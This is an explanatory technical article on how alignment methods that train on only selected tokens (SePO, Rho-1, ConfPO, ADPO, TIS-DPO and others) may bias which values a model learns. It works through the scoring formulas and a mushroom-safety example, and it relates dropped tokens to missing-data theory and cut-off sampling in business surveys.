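# Selection bias in alignment training on tokens chosen by a scoring model

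## What does it mean to train a model on only some of its tokens?

Language models learn from text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of a training response has some influence on the model's parameters. Some newer alignment methods train on only selected tokens. A scoring model, which can be a second language model or a formula, gives each token an importance score, and a selection rule determines from the scores which tokens to keep. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained on the 30% of tokens that their scoring model ranked highest. Their method outperformed competing methods on three public benchmarks.

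Training on only some tokens is appealing because much of any response is commas, articles and predictable word endings. But the dropped tokens may not be a random sample. If the words that make an answer cautious or deferential tend to score low, training will repeatedly leave them out, and the finished model may have a different mix of values from the one it would have learned from all the tokens. Survey statisticians often face this problem when they draw conclusions about a whole population from the people who happened to answer.

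### Tokens, loss and gradient

According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 75-word answer is about 100 tokens. Punctuation marks can also be tokens, and the same word can become a different token when it has a space before it.

A language model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the data. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the next-token loss is

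$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability the model gives the correct token at that position. The loss on that token is 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, 4.6 if it is 0.01, and 0 if it is 1.

The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, its gradient is the sum of the gradients from each token. The full-token update is the step taken when that sum includes every response token.

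Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, show that most of these methods share one form. Up to a scaling for length, the update is

$$\sum_{t} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and the methods differ mainly in the coefficient $c_t$. A positive coefficient pushes the probability of token $t$ up, and a negative one pushes it down. Equal coefficients do not mean equal influence, though. When Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, measured the size of each token's gradient in a small sample of sentences, most tokens had very small gradients and a few had very large ones.

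### Three training settings

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses, with $c_t = 1$ for every response token. The standard recipe leaves out the prompt tokens by ignoring their loss, so that the model learns to answer questions and not to write them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open datasets, multiplies each token's loss by its entry in a mask, a list with a 1 for each token in the target response and a 0 for every other token.

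Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested whether this standard mask is a good one. They trained 525 models, varying the weights on prompt tokens and response tokens between 0 and 1. Across 15 combinations of base model and dataset, the standard mask never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by about 6.6% on average. Picking the best of 35 settings after seeing their scores tends to overstate its advantage, so the real gain is probably smaller. Still, the result suggests that the choice of mask matters, even when people make it by default.

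Preference training starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the loss for one pair becomes

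$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\sum_{t} a_t^{w} - \sum_{t} a_t^{l}\right], \qquad a_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)}.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and the rejected response (the winner and the loser).
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. For either model, $\pi(t)$ is short for the probability it gives token $t$ after the prompt and the earlier response tokens.
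- $a_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$. It is positive if training has made the token more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how closely the objective ties the model to the reference.
- $m$ is the margin, which measures how far the model has shifted towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

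The coefficient is $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for every token of the chosen response and $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for every token of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to 0 when the margin is large, so training concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker grades each one as a whole. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, samples several responses to one prompt and converts each reward into an advantage: the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that two of four answers to a maths problem are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0). The right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO then gives that number to every token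 in the response, so the comma in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. (A clipping rule also sets a token's advantage term to zero once its probability has moved too far in the favoured direction, which is a mask of a kind.)

### What a mask does to one pair

In this example, a prompt asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. The chosen response is "Probably not, ask an expert" and the rejected response is "Yes, it is safe". For simplicity, each word and comma counts as one token. The selection rule keeps "not" and "expert" in the first response and "Yes" and "safe" in the second. It therefore keeps 4 of the 11 tokens, so the kept share $f$ is about 0.36. The log-ratios below are invented values for a point partway through training, with $\beta = 0.5$.

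| Response | Tokens | Status | Sum of log-ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | "not", "expert" | kept | +1.4 |
| Chosen | "Probably", ",", "ask", "an" | dropped | +0.8 |
| Rejected | "Yes", "safe" | kept | −0.6 |
| Rejected | ",", "it", "is" | dropped | −0.2 |

With all tokens, the margin is 0.5 × (2.2 + 0.8) = 1.5. The mask removes the dropped tokens from both sums, which leaves 0.5 × (1.4 + 0.6) = 1.0.

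Dropped tokens stay in the text, but their own terms are removed from the loss. If "Probably" is dropped from "Probably not, ask an expert", the model still conditions on "Probably not, ask an" when it computes the probability of "expert", but no loss term directly trains it to open with that hedge.

The mask also changes how strongly training pushes on the remaining tokens. When the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ rises from 0.18 to 0.27, so each kept token gets a push about one and a half times as strong. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, derive both effects for their own masked version of DPO. They also point out that a token's probability can still change when its mask value is zero. The same parameters produce the probabilities of all tokens, so a step that raises the probability of "not" may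 also raise or lower that of "Probably".

These side effects can be large. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they taught a model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply, though "Yes" was in neither answer. In one model the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. They explain that the update follows the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. When the tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the direction that remains can favour a token with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened, with more worrying results, when they trained a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to prefer refusals of unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. None of these experiments used a mask. They show that a token's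 probability can change a lot even when the token has no term of its own in the loss, but they don't show which way the probabilities of dropped tokens will move under a given selection rule.

### The same problem as a poll

A school wants to know the average time its 1,000 pupils take to get there. Four hundred come by bus and take 40 minutes on average, and six hundred walk and take 10, so the true average is 22 minutes. The 1,000 pupils are the population, and those who answer the school's question are the sample. A pupil's inclusion probability is the chance that the pupil ends up in the sample.

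Suppose the interviewer stands at the bus stop and reaches each bus rider with probability 0.2 and each walker with probability 0.05. The expected sample is 80 bus riders and 30 walkers, with an average of about 32 minutes. This is about 10 minutes above the true average of 22. Bias is this difference between what a method gives on average and the truth. Repeating the survey on many mornings and combining the results makes the estimate steadier, but it stays near 32. Drawing 100 names from a hat has no bias, because every pupil has the same inclusion probability of 0.1, but one draw may give 20 minutes and the next 24. This scatter between draws is called variance, and a larger sample reduces it.

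Unequal inclusion probabilities cause bias only when they are related to the quantity being measured. A survey of journey lengths taken at a bus stop reaches more bus riders than walkers, but this would not bias the average if both groups had equally long journeys.

In training, the population is the set of all response tokens in the data, and the sample is the kept tokens. Each token's "answer" is its contribution to the gradient. The inclusion probability $p$ is the chance that the selection rule keeps the token. Bias is the gap between the average update from kept tokens and the full-token update, and variance is how much the update varies from one random selection to another. *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to reinforcement learning. It contrasts random selection, which gives every token some chance of contributing, with cutting every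 response off at a fixed fraction of its length. Under a fixed cut, the late tokens never contribute, however long training runs.

Part of the gap arises because a sum over fewer tokens tends to be smaller. Methods differ in whether they correct for this. Yang and colleagues divide by the number of kept tokens, while Saini and colleagues do not. For the values a model learns, a smaller training step matters less than a change in the step's direction.

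The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A poll doesn't change journey times, whereas each training step changes the model and therefore the contributions of all tokens at the next step. Also, the 22 minutes are a fact about the school, while the full-token update is only one possible target quantity, meaning what the training update is supposed to estimate. It is convenient because anyone with the data can compute it, but Chatterjee and colleagues found that full weight on the response tokens was best in only 18 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, so it is often not the best target. Another possible target is the update that people would endorse if they saw its effects, which is closer to the purpose of alignment but much harder to measure.

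### What "values" means here

Values here are measurable dispositions, such as honesty, caution or deference, that training can strengthen or weaken. The word implies nothing about whether a model has beliefs or feelings. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) use a similar working definition in *Values in the Wild*, their study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question, judging from the responses alone. If a user complains that a job does not fit and the model suggests reshaping the role, they read the suggestion as a sign of "personal agency". A response can therefore express a value through the option it takes up, even if no single word states that value.

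To tell whether training has changed a model's values, we need to score them before and after. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, put models in scenarios where they must choose between two actions, each favored by a different value. Another language model rates how well the choice fits each value, and the average over many scenarios gives a score between 0 and 1. The effect of training is the change in this score, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. An effect of 0.5 means that training closed half of the remaining gap to full adherence, and −1 means that the model's choices no longer fit the value at all.

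Liu and colleagues trained four base models on one value at a time and measured how each run shifted the other values in a set of 66. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best method based on the models' internal activations. Training on only some tokens might therefore weaken caution either because the mask drops cautious words or because the kept tokens strengthen another value that reduces caution.

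Does dropping the tokens that a scoring model ranks as unimportant systematically change which values training strengthens? If so, which methods from survey statistics could address it?

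## How does a scoring model decide which tokens count?

Most selection rules start from the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the text before it. Some rules compare this probability between two models, while others use only the model being trained. One rule instead counts how common each token is. The choice of rule matters because two rules that start from the same probabilities can keep opposite tokens.

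### Comparing two models

The idea comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on individual tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell clearly on only 26% of tokens. It started low and stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%. They concluded that ordinary training uses many of its updates on tokens that the model already knows or will never learn to predict.

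High loss alone doesn't show that a token is worth training on. The digits of a random phone number have a high loss, but no amount of training makes them predictable. Rho-1 therefore needs a second model, the reference model, which Lin and colleagues trained on a smaller set of carefully chosen text. A token's score is its excess loss, meaning its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model:

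$$s_t = L_\theta(y_t) - L_{\text{ref}}(y_t) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the model in training gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.6. The score is 2.30 − 0.51 = 1.79. If both models give a digit in a phone number a probability of 0.1, its score is 0. A token that both models predict with high probability also scores close to 0. Rho-1 ranks the tokens in each training batch by this score and keeps the top 60% for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and the top 70% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Once the model in training predicts a token about as well as the reference model does, the token's score falls and Rho-1 stops selecting it.

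The reference model determines which tokens are treated as worth learning. A token can rank low because it is unpredictable or because it is unlike the curated text. Lin and colleagues wanted the ranking to depend on the curated text, which they had picked to represent what the model should learn. But a reference model trained on blunt answers would probably give low scores to cautious wording, even if a careful writer would find that wording predictable.

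Selective Preference Optimization (SePO), the method of Yang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison on preference pairs. They first had GPT-4 assign a reward to every token in a sample of responses. In the chosen responses of an instruction-following dataset, the top 35.6% of tokens held 80% of the reward. Labelling a whole training set in this way would be expensive, so SePO uses a small model instead:

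1. Fine-tune a small model on example responses, and keep a copy as the reference model.
2. Train the small model further with DPO on preference pairs. Yang and colleagues call the result the oracle.
3. Score every token in the training data by its log-ratio between the two models, where $\pi(t)$ is again the probability a model gives token $t$ after the text before it:

$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{oracle}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)}.$$

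4. Keep the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response, and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected response.
5. Train the larger model on the kept tokens.

The oracles had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the models that learned from their selections had up to 13 billion. Here are the scores for the chosen response about the wild mushroom, with invented probabilities:

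| Token | Reference model | Oracle | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Probably" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.69 | dropped |
| "not" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.16 | kept |
| "," | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | dropped |
| "ask" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | dropped |
| "an" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.06 | dropped |
| "expert" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.10 | kept |

Thirty per cent of six tokens is 1.8, which rounds to two, so SePO keeps two tokens. Preference training has doubled the probability of the hedge "Probably", but two tokens rank above it, so SePO drops it. SePO ranks tokens within each response, so whether it keeps a token depends on the scores of the other tokens in that response. "Probably" would be kept with the same score if fewer tokens scored above it.

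In the rejected response, "Yes, it is safe", the tokens that preference training made less likely, such as "Yes" and "safe", get the lowest scores. If a rejected response contains a hedge with a high score, the mask excludes the hedge, so the loss doesn't directly push down its probability. Masking the hedge may therefore protect the value it expresses, whereas ordinary DPO would push down the probability of every token in the response.

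### Where the token rewards come from

Raters compare whole responses and never score single tokens. To get from one to the other, Yang and colleagues assume that the reward of a response is the sum of rewards for its tokens:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{r}(s_t, y_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before token $t$, that is, the prompt and all the response tokens so far. Let $V(s_t)$ be the value of that state, meaning the reward that the best possible model can expect from there on, less a penalty for straying from the reference model. If $\pi^*$ is that best model, a standard result in reinforcement learning gives

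$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \hat{r}(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The left side is the token's log-ratio, multiplied by the constant $\beta$ from the DPO loss. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change in prospects that it brings. When we add these terms over a whole response, each value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel except the first and the last. The last is zero, because nothing comes after the end. What remains is

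$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(x, y) - V(s_1).$$

The starting value $V(s_1)$ depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, so it cancels when we compare them. The log-ratios therefore explain the raters' choices exactly as well as the true token rewards would, and in this sense a model trained with DPO contains a token-level reward function.

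The assumption that token rewards add up to the reward for the whole response is weak. Any response reward satisfies it, since we could give the full amount to the last token and zero to the others. But many splits have the same total while scoring individual tokens differently, and we can't tell from the raters' choices which split is right.

The reference model's predictions affect which words get the credit. Suppose that raters like answers beginning "Probably not". If the reference model nearly always continues "Probably" with "not", a well-rated answer becomes more likely as soon as "Probably" appears, so that word gets a high score and "not" gets almost none. If the reference model continues with "fine" as often as with "not", more of the credit moves to "not". A word's score also can't depend on later text. For the same prompt, "not" has the same score in "Do not eat it" and "Do not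 hesitate to eat it", because the text before it is the same.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a random part of the data is enough to train the oracle. They prove that such an oracle will, on average, underestimate the reward of a whole response. The proof assumes that oracles trained on different random parts would average out to one trained on all the data, which may not hold in practice. Selection also requires ranking the tokens within a response correctly, which the proof doesn't cover. How far an oracle misjudges the reward of a whole response doesn't determine how well it ranks the tokens.

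SePO computes its scores once, before the larger model starts training. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, updates them as training goes on. In this method, Selective-DPO, the score of a token in a chosen response is

$$s_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and in a rejected response the sign is reversed. The rule keeps the top 40% of tokens. For chosen responses this is the excess loss from Rho-1. It selects words that the reference model finds more likely than the model in training does. In rejected responses it selects words that the model in training still finds too likely.

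The term "reference model" can mislead because it refers to different models in different methods. In SePO, it is the weaker of the two models, taken from before preference training. In Selective-DPO, it is ideally the better one, and Dong used a 33-billion-parameter reference model to guide a 3-billion-parameter model. DPO usually uses a frozen copy of the model being trained. That would work poorly at first because the two models start out identical, so every token would score zero and none could be ranked above another.

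### Using the model's own uncertainty

ConfPO, the method of Yoon and colleagues, needs no second model. It keeps a token if the model in training gives it a probability at or below the average for that response:

$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \tau, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Suppose the model in training gives the six mushroom tokens the probabilities in the "Reference model" column above. Their average is 0.39, so ConfPO keeps "Probably", "not", "ask" and "expert" and drops the comma and "an". Real responses contain more tokens to which the model gives a probability near 1, so fewer than half of their tokens fall below the average. In the two models that Yoon and colleagues tracked, the kept share was about 40% at the start of training and rose to 45% in one and 49% in the other by the end.

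The reason for this rule lies in the gradient. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}.$$

A small probability in the denominator tends to make the result large, and Yoon and colleagues found that improbable tokens had much larger gradients. A large gradient shows that a token would change the model a lot, but that doesn't mean raters cared about it. A rare surname, for example, can have a large gradient just because it is improbable. The test also treats chosen and rejected responses the same way, so it doesn't use the preference label.

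*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Token Masking, a method for supervised fine-tuning that drops every token with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so the rule drops tokens with a probability below 0.4, which are about 20–24% of the total. The model being trained scores the data once, before training begins. On the mushroom response, the rule would drop "Probably", "not", "ask" and "expert" and keep the comma and "an", which is the exact reverse of ConfPO's choice.

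Each method suits its purpose. Improbable tokens change a model most, and Yoon and colleagues wanted to change what the model prefers. Wu and colleagues wanted a model to learn programming or mathematics without losing its other skills, so they avoided large changes. Using Wu and colleagues' mask to teach a model a new value would probably remove many of the words that express that value, because the model doesn't yet expect them.

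In reinforcement learning, many rules use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens $v$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The entropy is 0.20 if the model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, and 0.69 if it gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens in a model's answers to math competition problems. About half were below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672, which is close to the value for an even split between two tokens. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "unless" and "suppose", which can change the direction of an argument, while word endings and pieces of code had the lowest. They train on the 20% of tokens in each batch with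 the highest entropy.

Entropy depends on the position and the text before it, not on which token the model then picks. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the model picks the unlikely one, a rule like ConfPO would keep it because its probability was low. The entropy rule would normally drop it because the model was nearly certain at that position. The selected positions also change slowly during training. At the end, about 87% of the top positions were the same ones that the original model would have picked.

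*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, a 2026 paper on selective fine-tuning, brings entropy into supervised training and combines it with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Entropy can be a misleading measure of how close a decision was. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to positions with one clear favourite and a long tail of very unlikely tokens. If the favourite has a probability of 0.91 and 900 other tokens have 0.0001 each, the entropy is about 0.91, higher than for an even choice between two words, although the next token is hardly in doubt. The paper instead uses the gap between the two highest probabilities. A gap of 0.9 or more gives a score of 0 and a gap of 0.3 or less gives a score of 1, so the clear favourite scores 0 and the even choice scores 1. The method then uses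 these scores to redistribute the credit for a response among its tokens, keeping the average unchanged.

Other researchers think that uncertain positions should count for less. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, argue that when many continuations are plausible, the single one that the model sampled says little about which way to train. They multiply each token's contribution by

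$$w_t = \exp\left(-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{H_i}{\log |\mathcal{V}|}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in their main experiments. They apply this discount only to responses that did worse than the average of their group, and successful responses keep full weight throughout. Because the sum runs from the start of the response, the weight can only fall as the text goes on. If the entropy averaged 0.3 with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the 200th token of a failed response would count for only 8% of its normal weight. A late mistake would then get much less correction than an early one.

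### Common words and shared words

ADPO, the method of Saini and colleagues, needs no model to score tokens. It counts how often each entry in the vocabulary occurs in 4,000 training pairs, in chosen and rejected responses together. If $c(v)$ is the count for entry $v$, the rule keeps that entry when

$$\frac{c(v)}{\sum_u c(u)} \le 0.002.$$

ADPO gives zero weight to every occurrence of any vocabulary entry that makes up more than 0.2% of the response tokens. For the Llama 3 tokenizer, this removes 50 entries, including "the", "can", "you", the comma, the line break and the digit "1". These entries accounted for 36% of all tokens in new responses. Similar lists for two other tokenizers covered 38% and 41%, so ADPO keeps 59% to 64% of tokens, depending on the tokenizer. In the mushroom response, it would drop only the comma.

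The mask ignores context, so it removes "can" from both "This can kill you" and "You can eat this". It also removes the marker that ends a response, so no term in the preference loss directly trains the model on when to stop. SePO drops this marker only when its score ranks too low. Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens in chosen responses that end badly, for example after running on too long.

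Saini and colleagues drop frequent words because these appear about equally in chosen and rejected responses and so seem to carry little information about preference. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, give more weight to what the two responses share. They reason that if two answers to a question about the capital of France both say it is Paris, the shared part is probably what matters. Their method compares the model's internal representations of the tokens and gives a token more weight if the other response contains something similar. The two views are partly compatible, because almost any two English texts share the word "the", whereas only texts about the same thing share "Paris".

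Li and colleagues also describe an earlier method, SamPO, that selects tokens at random. When one response is longer than the other, SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from it as the shorter response has. This keeps the longer response from gaining influence through its length alone. If the responses have 100 and 150 tokens, each token in the longer one has an inclusion probability of two-thirds. In the other masks described here, the scores and the cut-off fully determine which tokens are included.

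### Weights in place of a mask

A scoring model doesn't have to exclude anything. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, use almost the same score as SePO but turn it into a weight. (TIS stands for token-level importance sampling.) They start with two contrasting models, $\pi^+$, which leans towards preferred answers, and $\pi^-$, which leans towards rejected ones. One way to get them is to give the same model two different instructions, telling it to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one. Another is to fine-tune one copy on the chosen responses and one on the rejected responses. The third is to train one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels. The weight is

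$$w_t = \exp\left(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(t)}{\pi^-(t)},\ -0.5,\ 1.5\right)\right),$$

where $\pi^+(t)$ and $\pi^-(t)$ are the probabilities the two models give token $t$, and $\mu$ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. The clamp replaces any log-ratio below −0.5 with −0.5 and any above 1.5 with 1.5, so that a few extreme scores can't dominate.

Weights therefore lie between 0.61 and 4.48 in chosen responses and between 0.22 and 1.65 in rejected ones. If the log-ratios were the same as in the SePO table, "not" would have a weight of 3.2, "Probably" 2.0 and the comma 1.0. SePO drops both "Probably" and the comma, while TIS-DPO would give "Probably" twice the weight of the comma. With TIS-DPO, a token that the scoring models score too low still has some direct influence on training.

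### The rules side by side

In the table below, a rule depends on the token itself if replacing the token with a different one could change the decision. A rule follows the model if its selection can change as the model learns. For reinforcement learning, the labels column refers to the reward.

| Rule | Tokens kept | Kept share | Random? | Depends on preceding text? | Depends on token itself? | Depends on label or reward? | Follows the model? |
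| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rho-1 | Highest excess loss in the batch | 60% or 70% | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SePO | Highest log-ratios in chosen, lowest in rejected responses | 30% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selective-DPO | Largest gap to the reference model, sign reversed for rejected responses | 40% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ConfPO | Probability at or below the response average | 40–49% | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
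| Selective Token Masking | Perplexity of 2.5 or less | 76–80% | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Entropy selection | Highest entropy in the batch | 20% | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, slowly |
| ADPO | All but about 50 frequent vocabulary entries | 59–64% | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| SamPO | Random sample of the longer response, all of the shorter one | Varies with length | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| TIS-DPO | All, with unequal weights | 100% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

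## What kind of missing data are the dropped tokens?

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. The classification shows when an analyst can safely work with the observed values alone. Dropped tokens are technically "missing at random", which sounds harmless, but training ignores the information that would make this category helpful. The closest parallel in survey practice is a design that deliberately leaves out all small businesses.

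### Rubin's three mechanisms

The statistician Donald Rubin started this classification in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), where he worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing. Suppose a survey asks people about their education and income, and some incomes are missing.

- The incomes are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the data. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) gives the example of a respondent who forgets to answer a question.
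- They are missing at random if the chance depends only on what the survey did record. Graduates may skip the income question more often than other people, but among people with the same education, high and low earners skip it equally often.
- They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even among people who look the same in the recorded data. For example, some people refuse to state their income because it is high.

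Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper doesn't contain the term "missing completely at random". The term came later, and Roderick Little and Rubin use it in their textbook on missing data.

Data that are missing at random can still give a wrong answer. Suppose a town has 500 graduates who earn 50,000 each and 500 other residents who earn 30,000 each, so the true average is 40,000. If 40% of the graduates and 80% of the others answer an income survey, the plain average of the answers is about 36,700. Because the surveyors know everyone's education, they can correct this by averaging the answers within each group and weighting each average by the group's size in the town, which gives 40,000.

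If no graduates answer, the incomes are still missing at random, because whether an income is missing depends only on education. But there are no graduates' answers to average or reweight. The correction therefore also needs positivity, the condition that every unit has an inclusion probability above zero.

### The scores are known, but training ignores them

For tokens, the missing value is the contribution to the gradient, and the score takes the place of education. We know the score of every token, kept or dropped. Most selection rules are also fixed, so the scores in a response or batch completely determine which tokens the rule keeps. If $M_t$ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one, $g_t$ is the token's contribution and $s$ is the list of all scores, then

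$$P(M_t = 1 \mid s, g_t) = P(M_t = 1 \mid s), \quad \text{which is either 0 or 1.}$$

The equality means that the contributions are missing at random given the scores. They meet the stricter of the two definitions of missing at random that Seaman and colleagues distinguish, which covers every pattern of missing data that could have occurred, not only the one that did. But every dropped token has an inclusion probability of 0, so positivity fails.

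The loss also doesn't use the scores of dropped tokens. It only adds up the contributions of the kept tokens, much like the plain average of 36,700 in the income survey. When an analysis doesn't use the scores, the contributions are missing not at random whenever score and contribution are related. They are strongly related in ConfPO, because it drops the probable tokens, which have small gradients.

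SamPO, which samples tokens at random from the longer response, has neither problem. It resembles a survey in which randomly chosen groups of people get different questions. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) calls such gaps "missing by design" and describes them as the easiest case to treat statistically.

### Cut-off sampling

Researchers who use a token mask choose the rule for what to leave out, so they know it exactly, whereas statisticians can only guess why people refuse to answer a survey. Many business surveys also leave out firms by a chosen rule. *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design* (Benedetti, Bee and Espa, 2010) describes a common design that includes every large firm (the take-all stratum), a random sample of medium-sized firms (take-some) and no small firms (take-nothing). A token mask usually has only a take-all and a take-nothing stratum.

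The motive is also similar. A few large firms account for most of the turnover in an industry, so surveying thousands of small ones costs a lot and adds little. Statistical offices typically set the threshold so that the included firms account for at least a set share of the total, according to *Determination of the threshold in cutoff sampling using response burden*. Canada's monthly survey of manufacturing, for example, leaves out the establishments that make up the bottom 2% of shipments in each province.

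SePO drops a much larger share of tokens. According to the GPT-4 labels from Yang and colleagues, keeping 30% of the tokens in chosen responses would leave out more than 20% of the reward, even if the oracle ranked the tokens exactly as GPT-4 did.

Benedetti and colleagues show that the bias of a cut-off survey comes only from the excluded firms. Let $t_{\text{in}}$ be the total turnover of the included firms, $\delta$ the excluded firms' turnover as a fraction of it, and $\tilde\delta$ the statistician's guess at that fraction. The estimated total is $(1+\tilde\delta)\,t_{\text{in}}$, and its bias is

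$$(\tilde\delta - \delta)\, t_{\text{in}}.$$

If the large firms included in a survey turn over 980 million and the excluded firms turn over 20 million, an estimate of total turnover that ignores the excluded firms will be 20 million too low, however carefully the survey measures the large ones. Similarly, more training data doesn't remove the bias of a fixed token mask.

In *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation*, a Statistics Sweden study, Elisson and Elvers (2001) remark that cut-off sampling may seem "a dirty method" because it sets some sampling probabilities to zero. They also point out that ignoring the excluded firms means making an assumption about them. Estimating a total this way requires assuming that these firms contribute almost nothing, while estimating a growth rate requires assuming that small firms grow as fast as large ones.

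Token masks involve similar assumptions. ADPO sums over the kept tokens, which approximates the full-token update only if the dropped tokens contribute little. SePO divides by the number of kept tokens, which approximates the average over all tokens only if the dropped tokens would, on average, change the model in the same way as the kept ones. SePO's assumption would fail if, for example, most of the hedges were dropped.

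Elisson and Elvers tested an assumption of this kind. They estimated the turnover of firms with 10 to 19 employees by assuming that turnover per employee was the same as in firms with 20 to 49 employees in the same industry. Compared with tax records, the estimates were 3% too low for textiles, 8% too high for metal products and 45% too low for leather. Without those records, they could not have known that the assumption was reasonable for textiles but badly wrong for leather.

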